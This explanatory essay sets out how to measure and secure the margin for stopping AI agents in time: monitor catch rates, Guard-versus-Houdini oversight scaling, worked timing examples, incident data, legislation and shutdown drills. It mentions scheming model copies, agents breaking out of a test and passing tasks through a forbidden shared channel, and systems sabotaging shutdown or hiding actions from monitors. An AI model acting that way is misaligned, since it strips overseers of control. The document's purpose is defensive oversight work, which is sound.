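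The model assumes that nothing reveals an irreversible action in advance. But someone may notice an agent collecting the passwords it needs to delete a database, and then a fast stop is useful again. So the writer should work out what the agent has to do before each irreversible action and whether anyone would see it.

Redundancy is the number of failures an operator can withstand, in any combination, and still stop the system in time. Suppose a company has three adequate stop routes, two of which use the same login system. If the login system and the third route both fail, the company can't halt the system, so the redundancy is one, not the two that counting routes would give. If a faster model then made the third route too slow, a login failure alone could prevent a timely halt, and the redundancy would be zero even though no equipment had changed.

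Duplication also protects software less than hardware, because two copies of a shutdown program have the same bugs. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) argues that hardware redundancy, a standard protection in nuclear plants, is less applicable to AI for this reason. Adding AI reviewers may not help much either. An essay on GreaterWrong, *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?*, points out that having a random colleague review suspicious code works in a company with very few spies. Having another copy of a model review the code would be useless if every copy were scheming, which is much more plausible than 90 percent of a company's employees being spies.

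A redundancy count can also be high when nobody uses the equipment. Perez describes an accident at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026. A man fell and got caught at the bottom of an escalator that had a marked stop button beside it. Anyone could have pressed the button without expertise or permission, but riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. A second button would have raised the redundancy count but probably would not have changed the outcome.

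The probability of a failed stop includes people who fail to act, provided the trials are realistic. It is misleading when it averages very different cases. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its monitoring caught 50 percent of malicious behaviour. But when Anthropic ran 40 specially designed attacks past the monitoring ten times each, half were never caught and only 8 were caught every time.

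If both figures come from the same trials, the 50 percent must be the share of attacks caught at least once. The share of attempts caught is lower. The 8 reliable cases account for 80 detections and the 12 intermediate ones for between 12 and 108, which makes 92 to 188 out of 400 attempts, or 23 to 47 percent. Treating 50 percent as the chance of catching each attempt would also greatly understate the risk. If attempts were independent, ten checks at that rate would miss about one attack in a thousand, but the actual monitoring missed 20 of the 40 attacks every time. An attacker who knew which ones were missed would use them, so the writer should report the failure rate for each type of attack and use the worst one.

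### The capability gap between overseer and system

The fourth measure comes from research on scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated supervision as a contest between a Guard and a Houdini that tries to defeat it. They rated both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is E<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini's is E<sub>H</sub>, the Guard's chance of winning is

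p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

Equal ratings give 50 percent. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time.

These ratings apply to a particular game. The researchers related them to general ability, which they measured with scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. In their model, skill at a game is flat until a system has enough general ability to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once further ability no longer helps. The slope of that line strongly affects the Guard's chances. If a Houdini has 400 points more general ability and each point adds one point of skill at the game, an otherwise equal Guard wins 9 percent of the time. If each point adds only half a point of skill, the Guard wins 24 percent of the time.

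The researchers had language models play four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed when the strongest system was 400 general points above the first Guard.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify the hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side of an argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
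| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The apparently much better figure for Debate is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time, while a player acting at random in the other games would almost never succeed.

These estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Suppose each point of general ability adds a point of skill, the target is 800 points above the first Guard, and the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage. Supervising the target directly succeeds 9 percent of the time. Two steps raise this to 25 percent and four to 33 percent, but eight lower it to 27 percent because there are more chances to fail. Without the Guard's advantage, extra steps only reduce the chance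 of success.

The games are simplified, and Engels and colleagues list several limitations. They told the models to be deceptive, and instructed deception may not resemble deception that a model learns in training. The backdoors were often obvious to people. Role-playing an escape is much easier than carrying one out, and stronger Houdinis did no better in the wargame. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often a company would lose control of its own agent.

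A capability gap is also a misleading measure of whether a system can be halted, because winning an argument with a system is different from cutting off its access. A clerk with a working emergency switch can stop an agent that is far better at programming. A monitor with the same rating as the agent may still fail if it reads the logs only once an hour. The measure is more useful for the detection part of the problem, where an AI monitor must find a fault that a stronger agent is trying to hide.

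Engels and colleagues add that the risk depends on how often oversight has to succeed. If each attempt fails with probability p, attempts take place at intervals of τ, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the time until the chance of still having control drops to half is

t<sub>1/2</sub> = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p).

With one attempt a month and a 5 percent failure rate, this "control half-life" is about 13.5 months. The same calculation applies when a failed stop causes permanent harm, so the operator needs to know how often emergencies occur as well as how often stops fail.

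### An example in minutes

For example, suppose an AI coding agent maintains an online shop's software. The harm is a faulty change that reaches customers, and the first detectable sign is an edit to a file the agent has no reason to touch. Staff normally need 20 minutes to stop the agent: 6 to detect the edit, 8 to decide, 2 to revoke the agent's credential and cancel the release, and 4 to confirm the halt.

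| Case, each added to the one before | Time to harm | Stopping time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As normally run | 45 | 20 | +25 |
| Most capable configuration | 24 | 20 | +4 |
| 25% allowance for modifications | 18 | 20 | −2 |
| Best stop route lost | 18 | 35 | −17 |

In its most capable configuration, the agent starts a dozen sub-agents that write and test parts of the change at the same time, which cuts the time to harm to 24 minutes. Subtracting a quarter of this as an allowance for changes before the next test leaves 18 minutes. The specification should state the calculation, because "25 percent faster" would mean dividing 24 by 1.25, which gives 19.2 minutes.

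The best stop route is lost if the credential system doesn't respond. In that case, staff spend 5 minutes trying it and 12 minutes disconnecting the servers, so acting takes 17 minutes instead of 2.

Testing each problem separately would have missed the danger, because the margin is negative only when problems are combined. Starting from normal operation, the most capable configuration alone leaves 4 minutes, the allowance alone leaves almost 14, and the lost route alone leaves 10. Whether the calculation should combine all three depends on how long they last. The sub-agents are available every day and the modifications may persist for months, so an outage of the credential system could easily coincide with both.

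The company can restore the margin by slowing the harm or speeding up the stop. Each row below starts from the worst case.

| Repair | Time to harm | Stopping time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 35 | −17 |
| Limit sub-agents to the normal number | 33.75 | 35 | −1.25 |
| Pause the agent automatically on an alarm | 18 | 23 | −5 |
| Add an independent backup for revoking access | 18 | 22 | −4 |
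| Automatic pause and independent backup | 18 | 10 | +8 |
| Hold every release for 30 minutes | 48 | 35 | +13 |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a limit on sub-agents, among other controls. This limit returns the time to harm to 45 minutes, or 33.75 minutes after the allowance. The paper also suggests that an agent should pass a shutdown signal to its sub-agents, and that each sub-agent should have a time limit in case it loses contact. If the platform enforces the time limit, it is safer to rely on than the signal, which works only if the main agent sends it.

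An automatic pause cuts the time for detecting and deciding from 14 minutes to 2. It will sometimes interrupt harmless work, so it's best to halt as little of the system as possible. Axios describes a commercial product, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The shop could let the software pause a session by itself and leave the larger stops to people. The pause alone doesn't restore the margin, because staff still lose 17 minutes when the credential system fails. A backup that takes 4 minutes fixes that, and the two changes together leave a margin of 8 minutes.

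Of the repairs in the table, only holding every release restores the margin on its own. The agent's speed doesn't affect the extra 30 minutes as long as the agent can't change the release system, so the 25 percent allowance doesn't apply to them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) goes further in answering the objection that a take-down can come too late. Under its scheme, nothing the agent writes can go anywhere important until it has passed review. If someone finds a problem after a change is accepted, staff trace everything that copy of the agent has contributed since the last clean point, remove it from every build, and check it again.

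A hold also delays urgent fixes, and it works only if someone checks for problems before it ends. If the monitoring misses the faulty edit, customers still receive the change after 30 minutes.

### One number or several minimums

Because of that weakness, reporting only "+13 minutes" is inadequate. The figure holds only if the monitoring detects the edit. If the monitoring misses one edit in five, the company has 13 minutes to spare in four cases and no chance of stopping the release in the fifth.

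A single number is useful because managers can compare it with a requirement, notice when it falls, and refuse to run the system when it is too low. For one harm with a reliable warning, the worst-case time margin is a defensible choice. For several harms, the lowest of their time margins is still meaningful because they are all measured in minutes.

Combining different measures into one score is much harder to defend. Suppose two companies are scored out of 100 for detection, speed, authority and fallback. One scores 95 on the first three and 0 on fallback, an average of about 71. The other scores 70 on all four. The first has the higher average, but it can't operate without its AI, so it will be very reluctant to stop it. The Sienickis likewise keep separate requirements for different failure modes because an aggregate could hide inadequate protection in one critical channel.

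*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection, the quality of the intervention, time, the mental load on overseers, and how well the system recovers. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop at each site where someone can halt an agentic system. Both proposals fit a margin expressed as a set of separate minimums better than one expressed as a single total.

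Each added minimum also makes a sound system more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 5 percent chance of failing each of five independent tests, it will fail at least one about 23 percent of the time. Staff who see frequent false failures may start to ignore them. The list of minimums should therefore be short, and each should cover something the others can't compensate for.

For the online shop, four conditions would be enough. The worst-case time margin must meet the requirement for every harm that gives warning. The agent must be unable to take irreversible actions that give no warning. A halt must still succeed in time after any single cause of failure, and the monitoring must achieve a minimum detection rate on the type of fault it detects least well. The company could still report the time margin as its headline figure, provided that the system cannot run if it fails any of the other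 three conditions.

Each minimum should apply to the pessimistic end of an estimate, because using the central value can change which of two repairs is chosen. Suppose tests show that the agent's time to harm, after the allowance, is 12 to 25 minutes, with a best estimate of 18. The automatic pause and independent backup, which the company has drilled often, halt the agent in 7 to 15 minutes. Disconnecting the servers, which the company has rarely practised, takes 28 to 50 minutes.

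| Repair | Central margin | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause and independent backup | +8 | −3 | +18 |
| Hold every release for 30 minutes | +13 | −8 | +27 |
| All three | +38 | +27 | +48 |

The hold is better than the pause and backup according to the central figures, but worse according to the lowest figures. Neither option guarantees a positive margin.

Treating the ranges as probabilities gives a less severe result, but it requires an assumption about how the two times are related. Suppose the time to harm has a standard deviation of 4 minutes and the stopping time has a standard deviation of 3 minutes. If they are independent and normally distributed, the pause and backup come too late in about 5 percent of cases. But a burst of activity could speed up the agent and flood the staff with alarms at the same time. With a correlation of −0.5, the failure rate rises to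 about 9 percent. The company would need records of real incidents to estimate that correlation, and it may have very few. With all three repairs, it doesn't need the estimate, because even the shortest time to harm and the longest stopping time leave a margin of 27 minutes.

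## Setting the required margin and checking that it exists

To judge whether a margin of 8 minutes is enough, someone must first decide how many minutes the system needs. For a reactor, that figure comes from accident analysis. There appears to be no published method for setting it for AI, so the calculations below are provisional and use invented figures. They continue the example of the online shop, whose coding agent might release a faulty change to customers.

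### Choosing the figure

The required margin depends on the harm at stake, the uncertainty in the two times, and what extra margin costs. With the standard deviations used earlier, 4 minutes for the time to harm and 3 for the stopping time, the margin has one of 5 if the two are independent. The shop has two emergencies a year, and a late stop costs it $500,000. It can buy margin by holding every release for longer, at $1,500 a year for each extra minute. If M is the margin between the two central estimates, the expected yearly cost is

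1,500 × M + 2 × 500,000 × P(late stop).

| Central margin | Cost of delay | Expected cost of late stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | $7,500 | $158,700 | $166,200 |
| 10 min | $15,000 | $22,800 | $37,800 |
| 15 min | $22,500 | $1,300 | $23,800 |
| 20 min | $30,000 | $30 | $30,030 |

The total is lowest at about 14 minutes. That figure would rise only to about 18 if a late stop cost ten times as much, but to about 26 if the standard deviation doubled. The shop would therefore gain more from timing extra drills than from arguing about the cost of a late stop.

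That result assumes that delays follow a normal distribution, which makes very long delays extremely rare. They are more common in practice, for example when the finance director is on a long flight, so 14 minutes is better used as a minimum than as a target.

When harms such as deaths are hard to price, a writer can instead limit how often a stop may come too late. With two emergencies a year, allowing one late stop in 50 years means a failure rate of 1 percent, which requires a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, or about 12 minutes. Allowing one late stop in 1,000 years requires about 16 minutes.

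Another way to set the required margin is to choose, as reactor engineers do, specific surprises it must cover. If a fire alarm can empty the shop's office for 15 minutes, and the stopping time doesn't already allow for that, the required margin is at least 15 minutes. The writer can use whichever method gives the larger figure.

These figures apply to central estimates. If a writer has already used the shortest time to harm and the longest stopping time, adding 14 minutes would count the same uncertainty twice. The required margin then has to cover only surprises outside those ranges.

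Unnecessary stops also cost money. If the agent works 10,000 sessions a year and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of them, there will be 100 false stops, compared with two real emergencies. At $3,000 each, the false stops cost $300,000 a year. A second check before each stop might cut them to 10 but add 4 minutes to the stopping time. Holding releases for 4 more minutes would offset that delay and cost $6,000, so the check is well worth adding here. It would not be worth adding to a system whose time to harm nobody can extend.

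### The case against a very large margin

Disruption is the most common objection. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio argues in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a model's sudden withdrawal could disrupt business overnight, and that a switch triggered too readily could cause economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. The Indian Express raises the same concern about power grids and financial systems, where an abrupt halt could affect daily life.

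Attackers can also target the stop mechanism itself. If an intruder has a 2 percent chance each year of gaining control of any given remote switch, then with five independent switches, the chance of losing at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or nearly 10 percent. Perez therefore wants equipment that works independently of the agent to authenticate every stop command and verify the sender's authority. Each check takes time, so a more secure switch is usually slower.

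Perez describes proposals for processors that run only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their authorisation, and these involve the same trade-off. With hourly renewal, a regulator could halt a system within an hour by not renewing its authorisation. But a fault in the renewal service would also halt every legitimate system that relied on it.

Operators may also avoid a stop that costs too much to use. Suppose the invoice company's agent has become its only way of paying suppliers, and each halt costs $40,000. A suspicious pattern then appears that has a 10 percent chance of leading to a $300,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $30,000. A manager who compares the two figures leaves the agent running, even though a halt would take 10 minutes and 20 are available. If staff practised paying suppliers by hand and reduced the cost of a halt to $5,000, the same manager would halt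 the agent.

A specification should therefore limit the harm a halt causes as well as its length. It could require that the company be able to make its most urgent payments for two days without the agent, and that staff demonstrate this in a drill. The company could also fall back on a weaker model, provided that model doesn't have the same fault.

These objections apply more to switches that shut down a lot at once than to extra time to stop the system. Holding a release for half an hour gives an intruder no new switch to use and interrupts nobody's service, and a cap on pending payments is equally hard to misuse. A large margin is easiest to defend when it comes from slowing the harm, or from stops small enough that a clerk will use them without asking permission.

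### What stopped 1,213 harmful systems

Perez's study of reported incidents is the largest body of evidence on whether people use the stops they have. Of the 1,213 incidents he kept, 972 involved no stop. His strict definition of a stop excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez still counts the incident as having no stop.

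In the other 241 cases, institutions did most of the stopping.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer's withdrawal | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Of the 972 cases in which no stop was used, Perez judged that one was available in 340 and possible but missing in 632. He didn't class a stop as impossible in any of them. The 340 cases are a reason not to calculate a margin from equipment alone, although the coding doesn't establish whether cost, ignorance or something else kept people from using the stops they had.

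The missing element was legal or institutional in 506 of the 632 cases and technical in 126. For agents, most gaps were technical, with 30 technical gaps and 5 legal ones. This sample is small and consists mostly of vehicles and robots, and only six of the technical gaps involved software agents. Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first coding. They agreed on what stopped the system in about 80 percent of cases, and they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in 60 percent. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because most incidents fall into one category. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on what stopped the system and 0.32 on whether a stop had been feasible.

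The models' agreement didn't guarantee accuracy either. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five. The split between legal and technical gaps also depends on his rule that deepfakes and similar content count as legal gaps. A reader who thinks reliable screening of such content is technically impossible would class many of these cases as technical gaps.

The counts are most useful as evidence of which failures to look for, such as a stop that nobody uses or an agent built without one.

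### What laws, bills and standards ask for

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those apply to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law on intelligent information services, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The Korean law lets the head of any central agency call for an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. In Vietnam, developers must suspend or recall a system when necessary after a serious incident, and the authorities can require them to do so.

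| Text | Status | Time allowed for a halt | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 | None given | Written assessment of the oversight measures |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | None given | The developer's own risk assessment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill introduced in July 2026, stalled by September | "As soon as practicable" | Confirmation, then a government audit |
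| California's order of 18 September 2026 | Issued; recommendations followed in November | None reported | Recommendations on continuing independent verification |
| S.B. 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | "Promptly" | Written conditions for a shutdown |

None of the five sets a stopping time in minutes or hours, a pass mark for a drill, or a numerical margin.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a stop button or something similar for the people who oversee the system. No public authority has the power to press it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to suspend it when there is reason to think it presents a risk, even when used as instructed. The provider writes those instructions, and the organisation may have no independent way to find the risk. The Act's clearest deadlines are for reporting serious incidents, and they allow up to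 15 days. One of its recitals is more useful to a specification writer because it calls for operating limits that the system cannot override.

The Code of Practice comes closest to the subject because it uses the term "safety margin". Developers of general-purpose models can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Under Measure 4.1, they compare each systemic risk with their own acceptance criteria and include a safety margin in the comparison.

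| What the clause covers | Counterpart in a control margin | What the developer still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| A margin appropriate to the risk | Required margin | Its unit and size |
| Changes in the sources of risk, such as abilities gained after the assessment | Allowance for modifications | The expected growth and the date of the next test |
| Weaknesses of the assessment, such as under-elicitation | Upper estimate of demand | How far to raise the measured result |
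| Safeguards that someone evades or disables | Loss of a stop route | Which safeguards to leave out |

The clause covers most of the right subjects, but two developers could follow it and reach opposite decisions. Suppose both consider a model unacceptable once it can carry out attacks that would take a person 10 hours, and both measure its current limit at 4 hours. One multiplies that by 1.7 for growth and 1.5 for under-elicitation, gets 10.2 hours, and rejects the model. The other uses 1.3 for each, gets about 6.8 hours, and releases it.

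The Code's margin also lies between a risk and the limit of acceptability, rather than between the capacity to stop a system and the capacity that stopping it would require. If a risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 commits the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These steps affect who can obtain the model, but don't establish how quickly anyone could halt an agent already using it.

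In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would apply to systems whose computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices, and to companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Secretary of Homeland Security would issue an order and the company would carry it out, so the government would have no switch of its own.

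The order could come only after a "covered incident". If the incident is ten deaths or $100 million in damage, the time to harm has already passed. Other triggers can come earlier, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor. But incidents in structured testing don't count, and lawyers could argue over whether that exclusion covers an agent that breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July.

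The bill would penalize a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeys an order, but a daily penalty is too coarse to enforce a margin of minutes. The bill's verification provisions are stronger, requiring officials to check each halt through an audit, system data, an inspection or other forensic review. Officials would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and milder measures such as slowing a system or moving its work to a backup.

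The AI Emergency Button Act is a separate proposal. ITPro reports that on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one version, and that on 24 September Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name. ITPro does not mention a stopping time or test.

California's order asked for recommendations on an emergency shutdown mechanism and on ongoing independent verification that it works. According to Financial Express, Jason Goldman, one of the four advisers the state then named, asked who checks a company's claim that its model can be shut down. The recommendations of 18 November call for the state to set baseline standards. Five days later, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reviewed three emergency-shutdown proposals from California and Congress, none of which was law at the time.

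S.B. 1047 would have gone further than the order. Its "full shutdown" covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, so it would have applied to a fine-tuned version on the developer's own servers but not to one that a customer had downloaded. The bill also covered operators of large computing clusters in some circumstances, and would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

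Exact deadlines do exist for narrower purposes. California's AI Transparency Act gives a provider 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence after discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output, but the system keeps running for everyone else. In its 2022 Responsible AI Standard, a company policy, Microsoft asks developers to record how long it takes to roll back a system or turn off a feature everywhere. That record is close to a measured stopping time, though the policy sets no maximum.

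The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, deals with the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers whether people can observe a system's state, how control passes from the system to a person, what resources the transfer uses, and how to verify that control works. Transfer time is a useful addition to a stopping-time calculation, because taking over a task can be slower than interrupting it. The specification's stated scope doesn't include a minimum margin, so anyone writing a margin requirement would still have to supply the numbers.

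### How an outsider can check the claim

Few organisations have evidence to show an inspector. In a Kiteworks survey cited by ITPro, 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so the figure is a rough guide.

An inspector can begin with the safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a control margin should identify the configurations and harms it covers, the source of each time figure, the required margin and the reason for it, the cases left out, and the date the argument expires. The inspector should look for any fact that would invalidate the argument, such as a tool that the agent has now but didn't have in the tests.

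Someone other than the agent must produce the evidence. Perez points out that Anthropic's own policy describes a future in which AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments and are able to obscure evidence. The policy therefore sets a very high standard of evidence, which he considers a poor defence against a system that can tamper with that evidence. Outsiders also start from a weak position, because most of what they know comes from the developer. He notes that airlines don't build their aircraft but have their own engineers and flight data, and can also rely on an independent investigator.

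The inspector needs records that the company doesn't control. If the last payment instruction is at 10:12 in the company's log but there is another at 10:19 in the bank's log, the halt came no earlier than 10:19. With access to the raw logs, the inspector can also look for failed drills that the company left out of its average.

The next step is a stand-down drill, which Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes as a test of whether an agent told to stop has lost its access and stopped all activity. The article recommends giving agents no system access until the organisation is sure they will obey. No number of drills can provide certainty, so it is more workable to widen access as the record of successful halts grows, and to test ways of halting an agent that work even if it disobeys.

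The article also recommends testing agents as a team, and the July incident is a good reason to do so. If each of 12 agents stops 99 percent of the time and their failures are independent, at least one keeps running in about 11 percent of drills. Agents that work together can also leave tasks for one another. According to Perez, the OpenAI agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. None of the legal instruments he surveyed covers such a channel. A team drill should block the channel, check it for unfinished tasks, and measure the time to halt up to the last agent's last action.

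The inspector should also choose when the drill happens. Office hours make up about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a drill at a random time falls outside them roughly three times in four. Only one person at the company needs to know in advance, to prevent real damage. The inspector can plant the fault and choose which stop route to disable, then try the old credentials an hour later.

### Conditions for restarting

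Restarting too early can undo a successful halt, and the losses from being without the system create pressure to restart it. Perez found no instrument that establishes who may return an AI system to service or on what evidence. He proposes that every emergency order specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify them, and that the order expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary.

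Anthropic came close to this when it restarted in June 2026, because it trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated way around its safeguards before it restored full access. An operator should still recalculate the margin after any such repair.

Before restarting the agent, the invoice company could require that someone has identified the cause, the ledger matches the bank's records, the agent has new credentials, and the repaired configuration has passed a timed drill. The person who approves the restart should not be the one whose budget suffers while the agent is off. The company could then run a single copy, with at most 25 instructions pending, and allow all four copies only after another successful drill.
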